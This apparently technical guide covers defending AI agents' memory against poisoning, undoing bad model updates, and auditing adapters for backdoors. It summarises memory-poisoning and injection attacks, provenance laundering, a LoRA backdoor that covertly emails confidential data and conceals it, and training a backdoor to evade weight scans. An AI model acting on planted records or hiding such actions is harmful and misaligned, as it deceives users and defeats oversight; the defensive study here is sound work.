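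In Torres and colleagues' own defence, a judge model scores each record before the agent saves it. The judge rates seven points, including whether the record could change the agent's behaviour and how far to trust its source. A second model looks for signs that the text manipulated the judge, and another check screens records when the agent retrieves them. With the strictest settings, the share of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour fell below 12% on three models and to about 20% on Llama 3.1 8B. The defence had only a small effect on how well the agents did their normal work.

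The attackers in that test didn't know about the defence, and the team chose the scoring weights by intuition. Without the retrieval check, Llama let 77% of the hostile records through the strictest saving rules, compared with an average of 15% for the other three models. The example service's model is the same size as Llama, so the operators should use a stronger model as the judge, even if a small one writes the answers.

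A trust score replaces the yes-or-no decision with a number that stays with the record. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues had a guard model score each candidate record from 0 to 1, then lowered the score for suspicious patterns and as the record aged. Records that scored below a threshold could not be stored or added to later prompts.

With GPT-4o-mini as the guard, the system rejected all 23 candidate records, good and bad. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 and gave each a perfect score of 1.0, although 54 of the 82 were hostile. The score measured the model's confidence, which was very high for well-phrased attacks. The system made these errors even though it could compare answers with the correct ones in the data set, which a live service can't do.

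Lowering scores with age makes little difference to a record that starts at 1.0. If a score fades as e^(−t/90), with t in days, and the threshold is 0.5, a hostile record with a score of 1.0 stays in use for 62 days, while a genuine record that the guard scored at 0.6 drops out after 16 days.

### Asking the user

The service could ask the user before it saves a record. On a shared store, someone other than the writer has to confirm it, since an attacker like MINJA's would approve his own record. On a private store, the user is the right person to ask, but the service should ask outside the chat and show the exact record and its source. The conditional attacks in Dash and colleagues' study rely on an ordinary "yes" to some other question, and on OpenClaw they left a record more often than any other class of attack.

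Checking memories after they are saved is a weaker defence than asking the user to confirm them first. Microsoft advises people to review their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, but also says that users may not realise anything is wrong or know how to check. People will stop reading confirmations if they see too many, so the service could save harmless preferences without asking and request confirmation only for records that affect payments, recipients, passwords or code that the assistant will run.

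### Authority that depends on origin

A service can restrict what a memory record may be used for based on where it came from, without judging its text. For example, a payment instruction could lead to a payment if it came from the user, but not if it came from a web page.

The label is easy to lose. When the assistant summarises the supplier's guide in its own words, a simple system will label the resulting note as the assistant's work, with no record of its untrusted origin. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this laundering and describes two other ways to do it. A trusted tool can repeat text that an attacker gave it, or the attacker can plant the same claim in several places so that the copies seem to confirm one another.

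Louck's system, TMA-NM, follows four steps.

1. When a record arrives, the service labels it by the channel it came through, such as the user's own message, a trusted tool or an outside page. Nothing in the text can change the label.
2. A record made from other records takes the lowest label among them: label(new) = min(label of each source). A summary of an outside page therefore stays untrusted, and so does the output of a tool that received untrusted text.
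3. Before a consequential action, such as a payment or a change of settings, the service checks whether an untrusted record supplied the important value, for instance the account number.
4. If one did, the service goes ahead only when at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves that exact action. The approval works once and becomes void if the value changes.

If the assistant reads in an email that a supplier has a new bank account, it can store the claim and mention it. It would need confirmation from, say, the company's supplier register and the bank before paying that account without asking.

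Louck compared this with simplified versions of earlier defences on eight models from six companies. The lineage defence tracks which records came from which, but treats a record as trusted when the link is unclear. The single-session defence tracks untrusted text within a conversation and treats stored memory as clean.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed |
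|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Trust scores based on content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Single-session tracking | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Louck also rebuilt four published attacks. They succeeded 38% of the time against an undefended agent, but TMA-NM stopped all 1,152 attempts. A defense that blocked everything would also stop every attack, so the last column matters. In a separate test, removing confirmation by trusted sources left attack success at zero but cut the agent's task completion rate from 96% to 77%.

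Louck wrote the defence, the benchmark and the versions of the rival defences, and ran the test himself. The zero also follows almost directly from the design, because these attacks can't succeed if every label is correct and the service refuses every unconfirmed action that rests on an untrusted record. The experiment shows that the software applies its rule and that legitimate work can continue, but nobody appears to have tested how often a real service would get the labels right.

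The trusted sources must also be independent. When Louck let the attacker control two of them, 67% of attacks succeeded. Requiring three sources stopped those attacks, but an ordinary invoice may not have three independent sources, and he didn't measure how often even two exist. In a real system it can be hard to tell which record supplied a value, particularly if the model combined several records to produce it. Because a single untrusted source lowers the label of a whole summary, an assistant that reads many outside documents will accumulate notes it can't act on without asking.

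The recommendation buttons that Microsoft found would probably get past this defence. Clicking one places the company's text in the user's message box, so a system that labels text by channel could record it as the user's instruction. The service should treat text filled in by a link as outside text, even after the user presses send.

Correct labels wouldn't be enough either, because TMA-NM controls an assistant's actions but not its answers. An assistant could still recommend the company that planted the record. Louck accepts this limit and suggests showing the source of untrusted memories in the answer. The user could then see that the praise came from the company's own website, if she noticed the source. For questions about products, health or money, the service could go further and leave untrusted records out of the prompt.

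## Undoing a bad update

Some bad updates will get past every gate and filter, and the operators then have to remove what the system learned from them, ideally without losing anything good it has learned since. This is hard with shared weights and fairly easy with a per-user adapter. With memory records, the difficulty depends on software details that are easy to overlook.

### Restoring a checkpoint

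Suppose the example service updates its shared weights every five hours, as Cursor does, and one update teaches the model to recommend an unsafe software package. An engineer notices 72 hours later. By then the service has released 14 more checkpoints, each trained from the one before, so all of them may have the same fault. Restoring the last clean version discards the bad checkpoint and the 14 after it, along with any improvements they contained. If one of the 14 had corrected the faulty database pattern, users would start getting that pattern again.

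1. Stop training and releases, so that no new checkpoint inherits the fault.
2. Find the last clean checkpoint. With 15 suspects, the operators can test the middle one, then the middle of whichever half remains, and four tests are enough. This works if the fault appeared at once and stayed. Slow drift has no first bad checkpoint.
3. Run the current gate on the old checkpoint, since the tests may have changed, and load it on every server.
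4. Resume training from the state saved with that checkpoint. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, so a full saved state takes at least 48 gigabytes instead of 16. At 33 checkpoints a week, that comes to about 1.6 terabytes.

A service that updates its model every two weeks would usually lose one update by rolling back, as OpenAI did when it returned to the previous version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

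It is tempting to subtract the bad update and keep the rest. If θ₀ is the clean checkpoint, b is the change that the bad update made and uᵢ is the change from the i-th update after it, the current weights are

θ₀ + b + u₁ + u₂ + … + u₁₄

Subtracting the bad update b from the weights is easy, but later updates also depend on b. Training computed them from weights that already contained b, using replies the faulty model wrote. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019) lists this dependence among the reasons it is hard to remove data from a trained model.

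### Replaying the log without the bad data

The operators can instead go back to the clean checkpoint and repeat the later training without the bad data. Abdullah X built a system that does this exactly (*Unlearning at Scale*, 2025).

1. During the original training, the system logs which examples went into each small batch, along with the random seed, the learning rate and the step number.
2. When the operator names the bad examples, the system finds the first step that used one of them and loads the last checkpoint before that step.
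3. It builds a copy of the data without the bad examples and repeats every later step in the original order. Wherever a bad example used to be, it inserts a dummy with zero weight.

The dummies keep the remaining examples in their original batches. Closing the gaps produces a different model, though not necessarily a worse one.

X compared each replayed model with one from a separate run that gave the bad examples zero weight. The two models matched in every bit, at sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters. The two runs shared most of their code, so a bug in that code could have affected both. X used one graphics processor at a time and doesn't claim an exact match when several are used together.

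The log itself is tiny, about 4 megabytes for the largest model, and most of the cost is in repeating the training. If m bad examples fall at random places in a run, they divide it into m + 1 stretches of equal average length, and only the first stretch needs no repeating:

expected share to repeat ≈ m / (m + 1)

On average, removing one bad example means repeating half of the run, and removing 20 means repeating 95%. Removing an attacker's 100 ratings would mean repeating 99%. Repeating 72 hours of updates should take less than 72 hours, because the service doesn't have to wait for users to respond again, but it needs nearly all of the original computation.

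Replay takes less compute when the bad examples come late in training. In one test with late bad examples, X repeated only 41% of the steps. The example service could therefore train on ratings from new accounts last in each run, since it is more likely to need to remove those ratings.

X trained on fixed collections of text, so its experiments didn't have a problem that live training adds. Suppose 20 hostile accounts taught the model to recommend the unsafe package. Honest users then received that recommendation, and some gave it a thumbs-up. A replay that drops only the hostile ratings still trains on those thumbs-ups, so the model may learn the recommendation again. The operators should also drop every rating on a reply that shows the fault. The remaining replies come from checkpoints that no longer exist, so training on them carries the usual risks of old data.

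None of this is possible unless the service kept the log and a clean checkpoint from the start.

### Training in separate shards

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a method called SISA to make exact deletion cheaper. The letters stand for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated.

1. Divide the training data into shards, with each example in only one.
2. Train a separate model on each shard. Add the shard's data one slice at a time, and save a checkpoint before each slice.
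3. Combine the models' answers, for instance by majority vote.
4. To delete an example, return to the checkpoint before its slice and retrain that one model from there.

To count as successful, training on an example and then deleting it must give the same distribution of models as never training on it. SISA is designed to meet this strict standard by retraining, which avoids having to estimate how the example changed the weights.

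The experiments used 20 shards of 50 slices each. Deleting eight examples from a set of shopping records was 4.63 times faster than retraining everything, and deleting 18 from a set of house-number photographs was 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, deleting 39 examples was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced that loss to about two points.

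An attack by many accounts removes much of the benefit of sharding. Twenty hostile accounts assigned at random to 20 shards would affect about 13 of them. A language model service would also have to run 20 models for every reply, the same computing requirement that limits voting as a defence against poisoning.

### Unlearning

Unlearning changes the current weights so that the model stops producing the bad output, without repeating the training. The usual approach makes the bad examples less likely while penalising changes to other answers. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, calculate the change as

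Δ = η G⁻¹ ∇L

where L is the model's loss on the bad examples, η is the step size and G measures how much a given change in the weights alters answers to ordinary requests. Multiplying by G⁻¹ makes the step small in directions that ordinary answers depend on. A full G would need a row and a column for every parameter, so the team approximates it. They call the method K-FADE.

In one test, a model learned facts about invented authors, and K-FADE was then used to make it unlearn some of them. Its answers were afterwards statistically close to those of a model retrained without those facts. It scored 0.57 for remaining knowledge, compared with 0.60 for the retrained model.

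Unlearning can have side effects on unrelated skills. When McKinney and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge with an earlier method, ELM, the model gave irrelevant replies to simple C programs. After any unlearning, the example service would need to test the model's programming as well as the topic it removed.

Unlearned content also tends to come back with further training. McKinney and colleagues took versions of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned hazardous biology and trained them for another 200 steps of eight examples each. Nearly all of the lost performance on the biology test returned. With the earlier unlearning methods, even training on unrelated Wikipedia text restored it. K-FADE held up better than those methods against Wikipedia text, but not against related biology papers. The 200 steps use 1,600 examples, about as many as the ratings the example service collects in four hours.

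*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites an evaluation in which models treated with leading unlearning methods recovered more than 88% of the supposedly forgotten information. In this kind of test, researchers retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and ask about the others. If the others return too, the information was still in the weights. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its method removes information better than rival methods but also becomes less effective when someone trains the model on the forgotten data.

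One encouraging exception is JensUn, a method introduced in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025). It kept accuracy on the forgotten facts at 3% after further training, whether the new data was unrelated or close to what the model had forgotten, but this required 400 steps of unlearning instead of the default 200. In a harder test, accuracy on forgotten topics left out of the retraining data rose to 15% after 1,000 steps. These are the inventors' own results, and a live service may train for far more than 1,000 steps.

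McKinney and colleagues suggest saving Δ and adding it again after each later update. This restored part of the effect, even in models retrained on the forgotten material. An operator could use this method as a stopgap while preparing a clean retraining, provided the gate tests for the old fault every time.

### Restoring or deleting an adapter

With per-user adapters, exact retraining takes little compute because each user is effectively a separate shard. In the earlier case, where ten of the first user's 40 training examples contain insecure code, it means training a new adapter for that user on the other 30.

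1. Stop loading her adapter and answer her from the base model.
2. Restore the last adapter trained before the bad examples arrived, or delete those ten and train a new adapter on the other 30. At the speed measured for OPPU, that takes about 20 seconds.
3. Test the result, load it for her requests and remove the bad version from every server.

Keeping ten old versions of a 3.4-megabyte adapter for each of 100,000 users would take 3.4 terabytes. Restoring an old version loses whatever the user has taught the assistant since it was saved, while retraining keeps the good examples.

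She may also ask the service to forget her completely. The Separable Expert Architecture, from Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft AI, is a design for this case. It has three layers:

- a frozen base model that no user's data can change;
- four LoRAs that all users share, for security, code, data and general requests, which the team trained on separate collections of examples without user data;
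- a folder for each user, which holds a personal LoRA, a list of numbers that favours some shared adapters over others, and steering vectors, which the service adds to the model's internal activations to change its style.

In simplified form, an adapted weight matrix for user u is

W = W₀ + w₁B₁A₁ + … + w₄B₄A₄ + BᵤAᵤ

A router sets the weights w₁ to w₄ for each request, and the user's folder shifts them towards the subjects she usually asks about. To delete a user's data, the service tests the model without her folder, overwrites the folder with zeros and logs the deletion.

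The test compares word frequencies in new answers with those in saved answers from a model that has no personal folder:

D = Σ p(v) log[p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the share of word fragment v in the new answers and q(v) is its share in the saved ones. D is zero if the shares are identical. The model chooses its words partly at random, so two sets of answers from the same model also differ. The team estimated that this randomness alone produces a D of about 0.15, and accepted values up to twice that.

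| Threshold | Phi-3.5-mini, share passing | Llama-3.1-8B, share passing |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the noise | 24% | 17% |
| 1.5 times the noise | 51% | 60% |
| Twice the noise (used in the study) | 82% | 89% |
| Three times the noise | 97% | 99% |

Every row describes the same deletion, so the pass rate mostly reflects where the team set the threshold. Both sides of the comparison use the same shared weights with no folder loaded, and the team attributes the failures to randomness in the answers. The noise estimate of 0.15 may also be too low. If it were the typical difference between two runs of one model, about half of the results should fall below it, but only about a fifth did.

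A pass wouldn't prove much either, because that much noise could hide a small remnant. The pass rates cover only the model without a folder, so they don't show how often the test would catch a folder that was still loaded.

The guarantee therefore comes from the design, because training freezes the base model and the shared adapters, and a user's data can change only the files in her folder. Deleting those files removes everything the model learned from her. An operator can check this by confirming that the shared files are identical before and after training on her data. The guarantee would no longer hold under an extension that Schneider and colleagues suggest, in which operators train the shared adapters on users' data with differential privacy.

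Contamination between users, measured as the similarity between their answers beyond what the shared model explains, was 0.009 for Phi and 0.049 for Llama. But the four synthetic users each had a different speciality, which is the easiest case. Two security specialists with different tastes would be a harder test.

The folder also creates a risk, because it keeps a user's habits in one small, portable place. Someone who stole it could load it on their own copy of an open base model.

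### Revoking a memory record

Marking a memory record as revoked has an effect only if the software checks for the mark. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested this on five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep, Mem0, LangMem and Cognee.

Each system received an old policy that permitted something harmful and a new one that prohibited it. In one of the nine scenarios, the old policy allowed staff to send personal data to outside companies. An agent then received an ordinary request, retrieved records from the store and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. Nine models each ran every scenario ten times, for 810 trials per configuration.

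Revocation failed in three ways.

- The system never recorded it. When the researchers described the policy change in ordinary text, Mem0, LangMem and Cognee stored both policies and marked neither as revoked.
- The system recorded it but hid the mark. Zep returned revoked records without their status, so an application had no way to filter them out.
- The system recorded it and showed the mark, but still returned the record. Graphiti did this by default. Mem0 did it only after the researchers turned off its usual filter.

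Agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials across the two configurations that exposed revoked records. The old policy ranked above its replacement in every scenario, perhaps because its wording was usually more absolute. Agents saw only the text of the two policies, without dates or status, so they could not tell which was current.

| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
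| Tell the agent to ignore outdated facts | 37.2% |
| Check the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| Leave revoked records out at retrieval | 0% |

The rate varied from 15% to 60% between models, but stronger models were not consistently safer. Agents took the unsafe action in 81% of trials when the prompt did not prohibit it and in 13% when it did, although the two groups of scenarios also differed in other ways.

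The filter has to cover every agent that reads the store. Shen and colleagues asked a second agent, working independently, which action the policy required. When the first agent had acted unsafely, the second chose the same action 96% of the time. Both had retrieved the same revoked record, so the second agent was a poor check on the first. When the filter was on for all agents, neither acted unsafely.

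For systems that don't expose a usable mark, Shen and colleagues built a guard between the agent and the store. It withholds records marked as revoked, then withholds the older record in any pair it finds contradictory. When the policy change arrived as ordinary text, the guard reduced unsafe actions on Zep from 364 to 315 out of 810. Unsafe actions rose from 44 to 53 on Cognee and from 81 to 83 on Graphiti, because the guard sometimes wrongly treated other pairs of records as an old policy and its replacement. The increase on Graphiti is too small to mean much.

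When records had no dates, an early version of the guard treated the one ranked higher in the search as newer. On a store without dates, it kept the revoked policy and withheld the current one, and unsafe actions rose from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both records and reports the conflict when it can't determine which is older.

If the company in our example goes back to `get_invoice`, the operators should therefore do four things.

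1. Mark the `fetch_invoice` record as revoked and store the new rule with its date.
2. Filter out revoked records in every search, before any text reaches a model.
3. Search for the command in other records, and correct or revoke those that came from the old one.
4. Ask for an invoice script and check that the new rule appears among the retrieved records and the old one doesn't.

Restoring the whole store from yesterday's backup is quicker when many records are bad, but it also brings back anything users deleted today. The memory-security survey by Lin and colleagues requires a restored store to respect deletions and revocations made after the backup, so the service should reapply them before putting the store back into use.

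### Copies that survive deletion

Deleting a false record may not fully undo a bad update, because a service makes copies of what it learns, often in a different form. If operators delete a false record that a company's invoices have moved to another server, that server's address may still be in a conversation summary, in a procedure the agent wrote for itself and in scripts an engineer kept.

An agent can also turn a revoked record into a new one. Shen and colleagues saved an agent's unsafe decision as a new record and then turned on the retrieval filter. Later agents still acted unsafely in 72% to 83% of cases, because the new record had no revocation mark. When the decision went through Graphiti's normal writing process instead, the system usually didn't store it, and later agents acted unsafely in 8% to 13% of cases.

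Lin and colleagues describe a similar result for skills that an agent derives from its earlier work. Removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance, while also removing every skill derived from them recovered more, though not all of it.

The way a service writes summaries affects how much it has to delete. Lin and colleagues tested LinEra, which makes every memory derived from a deleted source unreadable. When each memory summarised a whole session, deleting 1% of the conversation turns removed 73% of the derived memories, and the F1 score on later questions fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When each memory covered only four turns, the same deletion removed 3.8% of them, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. The example service should therefore write short records that each draw on few sources, so that deleting one source doesn't remove many records.

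Conversations already in progress are easy to miss. A model that has read a record may have put its contents into a plan or summary that it is still using. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) found that an agent told to forget information still leaked it in 70% to 100% of cases when probed repeatedly. Measured leakage fell to zero with a method that kept the part of the session before the record appeared and regenerated the later steps that depended on the record. On the example service, it would be simpler to end the affected sessions and start new ones.

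Training copies information into an adapter's weights, where a text search can't find it. If the engineer kept the scripts with the false address, her adapter may have trained on them, in which case it will retain the address after the record is deleted. The operators need to remove those scripts from her training set and retrain her adapter.

With Merge-then-Adapt, an anchor user's adapter forms part of about 2,000 other people's models in the example, so deleting the anchor's folder would leave the bad update in all of them. After building a clean anchor, the operators would need about 11 hours on one processor to retrain the 2,000 adapters at 20 seconds each.

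Data is hardest to remove from pooled updates, where the service has trained its shared weights, or a network that generates adapters, on many people's data together. Deleting the original ratings doesn't change these weights. Differentially private training limits each person's effect, but Bourtoule and colleagues point out that it never reduces the effect to zero, so it can't replace deletion. The operators have to restore an older checkpoint, replay the updates without that data, or retrain fully.

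Restoring a backup or saved checkpoint can also bring back a deleted lesson. X's system, for instance, removes bad examples from its replay data but doesn't search backups and caches for copies.

### Checking that an undo worked

1. **Reproduce the fault first.** Run the test on the bad version and confirm that it fails. In one of X's experiments, exact deletion hardly changed the answers about the deleted examples, but nobody had checked how well the original model had learned them. The comparison therefore says little about forgetting.
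2. **Run enough tests afterwards.** If the fault appears in none of n independent tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that it is below 1%, the operators need about 300 clean results.
3. **Compare with a clean reference.** Use a version that never learned the lesson, such as the earlier checkpoint or an adapter retrained without the bad data.
4. **Test the good lessons.** Check that the `fetch_invoice` record, the safe database code and the first user's short answers still work, or list which of them the undo removed.
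5. **Confirm what is running.** Compare the checkpoint and adapter files on every server with the approved ones, since one server with an old copy can keep serving the fault.
6. **Inspect the retrieved records.** A safe answer may only mean that the model ignored a revoked record this time. Run the search for every agent that uses the store and look at what it returns.
7. **Follow the copies.** Check summaries, derived skills, open sessions, personal training sets and any shared update that used the data. Repeat the test with each affected adapter and memory store loaded.
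8. **Test again after the next update.** This matters most after unlearning, because ordinary training can bring the fault back.
9. **Rehearse a restore.** Load a backup on a separate machine, apply the later deletions and check that the fault stays away.
10. **Deal with what has already left the service.** At a million requests a day, the faulty checkpoints wrote about three million replies in 72 hours. Restoring old weights doesn't remove the unsafe package from anyone's computer, so the operators must find the affected users and tell them.

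## Recording and inspecting what changed

Most ways of undoing an update depend on records kept beforehand. Auditors need the same records to find out what the system learned, which data it learned from and how its answers changed.

| Option | What it learned | Which data taught it | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Nobody can read it from the numbers | The batch log, which mixes many users' data | Tests of the old and new checkpoints |
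| Per-user adapter | Nobody can read it from the numbers | One user's training set | Replies with and without the adapter |
| Memory record | Anyone can read it | The source conversation or page, if the record links to it | Replies with and without the record, which also depend on the other records retrieved |

### Fields for an audit trail

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Even a tiny change to the file changes the hash, so an auditor can use the hash to check that a file is the one named in the log.

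| Update | Fields to record |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Parent checkpoint; data batches, with the number of examples from each account; versions of the reward and any judge model; training code, settings and random seed; gate results and testers' objections; approver; dates in service |
| Per-user adapter | Owner; hash of the training set; base model version; rank and adapted layers; results on held-out replies and safety tests; hash and signature of the file |
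| Memory record | Writer; source conversation or page; any records it summarises; who can retrieve it; when the fact became true, when the service stored it and when it stopped being valid |

The log should include the reward version because training on the same data with a different reward can produce different behavior. Composer began to edit less because of a quirk in Cursor's reward, which an auditor looking only at users' sessions could have missed. The log should also include testers' objections, which can point to problems that automated tests miss, as they did with GPT-4o.

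A memory record needs both the date a fact became true and the date the service stored it. Suppose the company renamed its command in March and the service stored the change in April. If a script from late March uses the old name, the service hadn't yet stored the new one. The same mistake in May suggests that the search failed. Defences that limit a record's authority by its origin get their labels from the writer and source fields.

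The service should also log the checkpoint, adapter hash and memory records used for each reply. At 300 bytes per reply, a million requests a day produce about 110 gigabytes a year. Without this log, the operators can't tell which users received answers from a bad update.

### Why a readable record can still surprise

Suppose the store holds the record "Copy the layout of last month's invoice script." The record looks harmless, but last month's script uses the old name, `get_invoice`. If the search returns this record and misses the one about `fetch_invoice`, the assistant may copy the old name. Other records can also make a bad one less harmful, as the genuine records did in tests by Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues.

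A store with 40 records has 9,880 possible sets of three, too many to test for every user. An auditor can instead take real requests from the reply log, run each one with and without a given record, and count how many answers change in substance. Each version needs several runs because the model's output is partly random.

### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

A change to a model's weights can't be read as text, but an auditor who already knows which behaviour is wrong can search for the training examples that taught it. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, did this for OLMo 2, whose developer publishes its training data. After DPO training, the 7-billion-parameter version sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. Nobody had planted this behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri found that in some training pairs,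 the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

Their method uses activations, the numbers a model computes inside its layers as it processes text:

v_behaviour = a(new reply) − a(old reply)
v_example = a(preferred answer) − a(rejected answer)

Here a is the average activation at one layer of the model before DPO training. If the two differences point in similar directions, training on that example probably pushed the model towards the new behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri averaged the first difference over 150 prompts, ranked all 378,341 training pairs by cosine similarity to it, and retrained the model without the highest-ranked pairs. They compared this ranking with two others, one based on gradients and one on a judge model's ratings of how toxic the answers were.

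| Pairs removed | Random choice | Gradient ranking | Judge ranking | Activation ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% harmful | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| 3,000 | 6.8% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| 12,000 | 8.2% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| 30,000 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 2.9% |

Ranking the whole set cost about $30 with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the top 30,000 pairs, instead of removing those pairs, cut the harmful rate to 1.7% but slightly lowered the model's mathematics score.

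Because the model was retrained, the result is strong evidence that the pairs helped cause the behaviour. But the 30,000 pairs are 8% of the data, and some of the behaviour remained, so the method found a broad class of examples rather than a few responsible ones. It may not find an attacker's 100 ratings among 140,000. The experiment covered only one behaviour in one model family. The formula also requires two answers, and a thumbs-down at the example service comes with only one.

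Sometimes a simple log field showing which model wrote each reply is just as useful. The answers in OLMo 2's training pairs came from 20 models, and a few supplied an unusually large share of the top-ranked pairs. Removing all data from the four models that the activation ranking identified as worst reduced the harmful rate to 2.3%, and using a variant of the ranking reduced it to 1.2%. The example service should record which checkpoint wrote each rated reply so that its operators can remove all of a checkpoint's data at once.

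### Comparing a model before and after training

An auditor who doesn't know which behaviour to look for can compare the model's internal activations before and after training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, by Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), does this on random web text unrelated to the training. The team averages the difference over the first five tokens of 10,000 texts and translates it into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top word was "Culinary". Adding the difference to the model's activations also made it write text similar to its training data.

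The team then asked GPT-5 to work out what each of 33 test models had learned. With these clues, GPT-5 did more than twice as well at naming the general subject as it did by only chatting with the models, and over 30 times better at naming specific details.

The trace mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data. A shared update at the example service covers thousands of subjects, and replaying old examples to prevent forgetting adds still more, so this method may reveal little about such an update. The method should work better on an adapter trained on one person's narrow range of work.

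In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the weights to calculate the directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer's output most, then monitor how strongly live requests activate those directions. The monitor records the range seen for each direction in ordinary traffic and flags anything outside it. In nine backdoor tests, it flagged 93% to 100% of replies to prompts with the trigger and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless prompts. A later paper by Khilar cites a range of 56% to 100% for the same method.

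With t monitored directions and n past requests, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. The standard setting uses 40 directions per layer, or 1,280 for a model with 32 layers, so this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 requests. The example service handles that many in about six hours. However, the monitor widens its normal range after each new extreme, so if an attacker uses the trigger during those six hours, the range expands to include it.

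Other researchers are trying to make such comparisons easier to read. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores two models give each possible next token on general text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether a network trained to describe activations in plain language can also describe the difference between two models.

Even a clear description can leave out the cause of a behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some internal features almost perfectly identified prompts containing the trigger but didn't necessarily control the switch. An auditor should change the part she suspects and check whether the behaviour changes too.

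### Scanning adapters for backdoors

A scan can test an adapter's behaviour or examine its weights. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* evaluates both methods on adapters that detect hostile prompts. With 25 poisoned examples, about 4% of the training set, an adapter learned to label as harmless any prompt that began with a reference to a particular internet standard.

The behavioural scan adds many phrases to the start of hostile prompts. It looks for one phrase that changes the answers far more than the rest, and for a high success rate across all of them. The scan works best when some of the phrases resemble the trigger. Adapters trained on one reference in the RFC series of standards responded to other RFC references 96% of the time, but to similar references from other standards bodies only 17%.

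*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check an adapter for a backdoor without running it. The method calculates five statistics for each of four attention matrices, such as how much of the update lies in its strongest direction. A simple classifier then compares these 20 numbers with those of 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters.

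Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to find the trigger itself. The method subtracts the trusted base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the changes act on each token in the vocabulary. It then compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tuned models:

z = (suspect's score − average clean score) / standard deviation of clean scores

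This comparison is needed because ordinary fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the model learns. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

| Scan | Models tested | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | 34 adapters, 1.5 billion parameters | 83–87% when no test phrase resembled the trigger | None |
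| Weights, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters for each of three models, 2 to 3 billion parameters | 100% | 0 of 50 for each model |
| Weights, Khilar | Fully fine-tuned models, under 1 billion parameters | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 | 2 of 6 clean models, or 0 of 6 after rescaling |

These clean samples are small. If a test raises no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 6%, which would mean about 6,000 false alarms across the example service's 100,000 adapters. If it raises none on six, the rate could be as high as 39%.

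Weight scans may also fail on larger models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* evaluated its weight scan by AUC, the chance that a random poisoned adapter looks more suspicious than a random clean one. AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion; guessing would score 0.50. The behavioural scan still worked at the larger size without new thresholds. The example model has 8 billion parameters, so its operators should rely mainly on behavioural tests and treat a weight scan as an extra check that takes little compute.

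An attacker who knows about a scan can train a model to evade it. When Khilar penalised the scan's statistic during training, the scan no longer identified the trigger, but the backdoor still worked every time. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know about their detector. Khilar also restored every scanned weight in a backdoored model to its original value, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time, so the scan had found a trace of the backdoor rather than its mechanism.

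Sampling random text from a model is a weak test too. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 samples from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, and only one was related to it.

The example service trains its own personal adapters, so it can inspect each training set as well as the finished file. Scans matter more for adapters from outside, such as those a customer uploads or an engineer downloads.

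### What a signature proves

Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (September 2026) reproduces an attack by such an adapter that Kaplan originally demonstrated in *The Mole in the Model* (2026). Kaplan trained a LoRA on about 200 invented examples for a drug company's assistant. When a request contained confidential research data, the assistant emailed the data to an outside address, then gave a helpful answer that didn't mention the email. The email tool was a dummy, so no data left the machine.

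Red Hat reports using 270 training examples, 130 of them poisoned, and training for about six minutes on one consumer graphics card. It tested four prompts: the two ordinary requests got normal behaviour, and the two confidential ones triggered the email. The trigger is a subject rather than a fixed phrase, so searching for suspicious strings won't find it. Both companies sell security products for this kind of problem. Their demonstrations show that the attack is easy, but not how often anyone uses it.

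Red Hat recommends recording who trained an adapter, on which base model and with which data, and then signing the result.

1. The trainer computes a hash of the adapter file and its record.
2. She signs the hash with a private key that only she holds.
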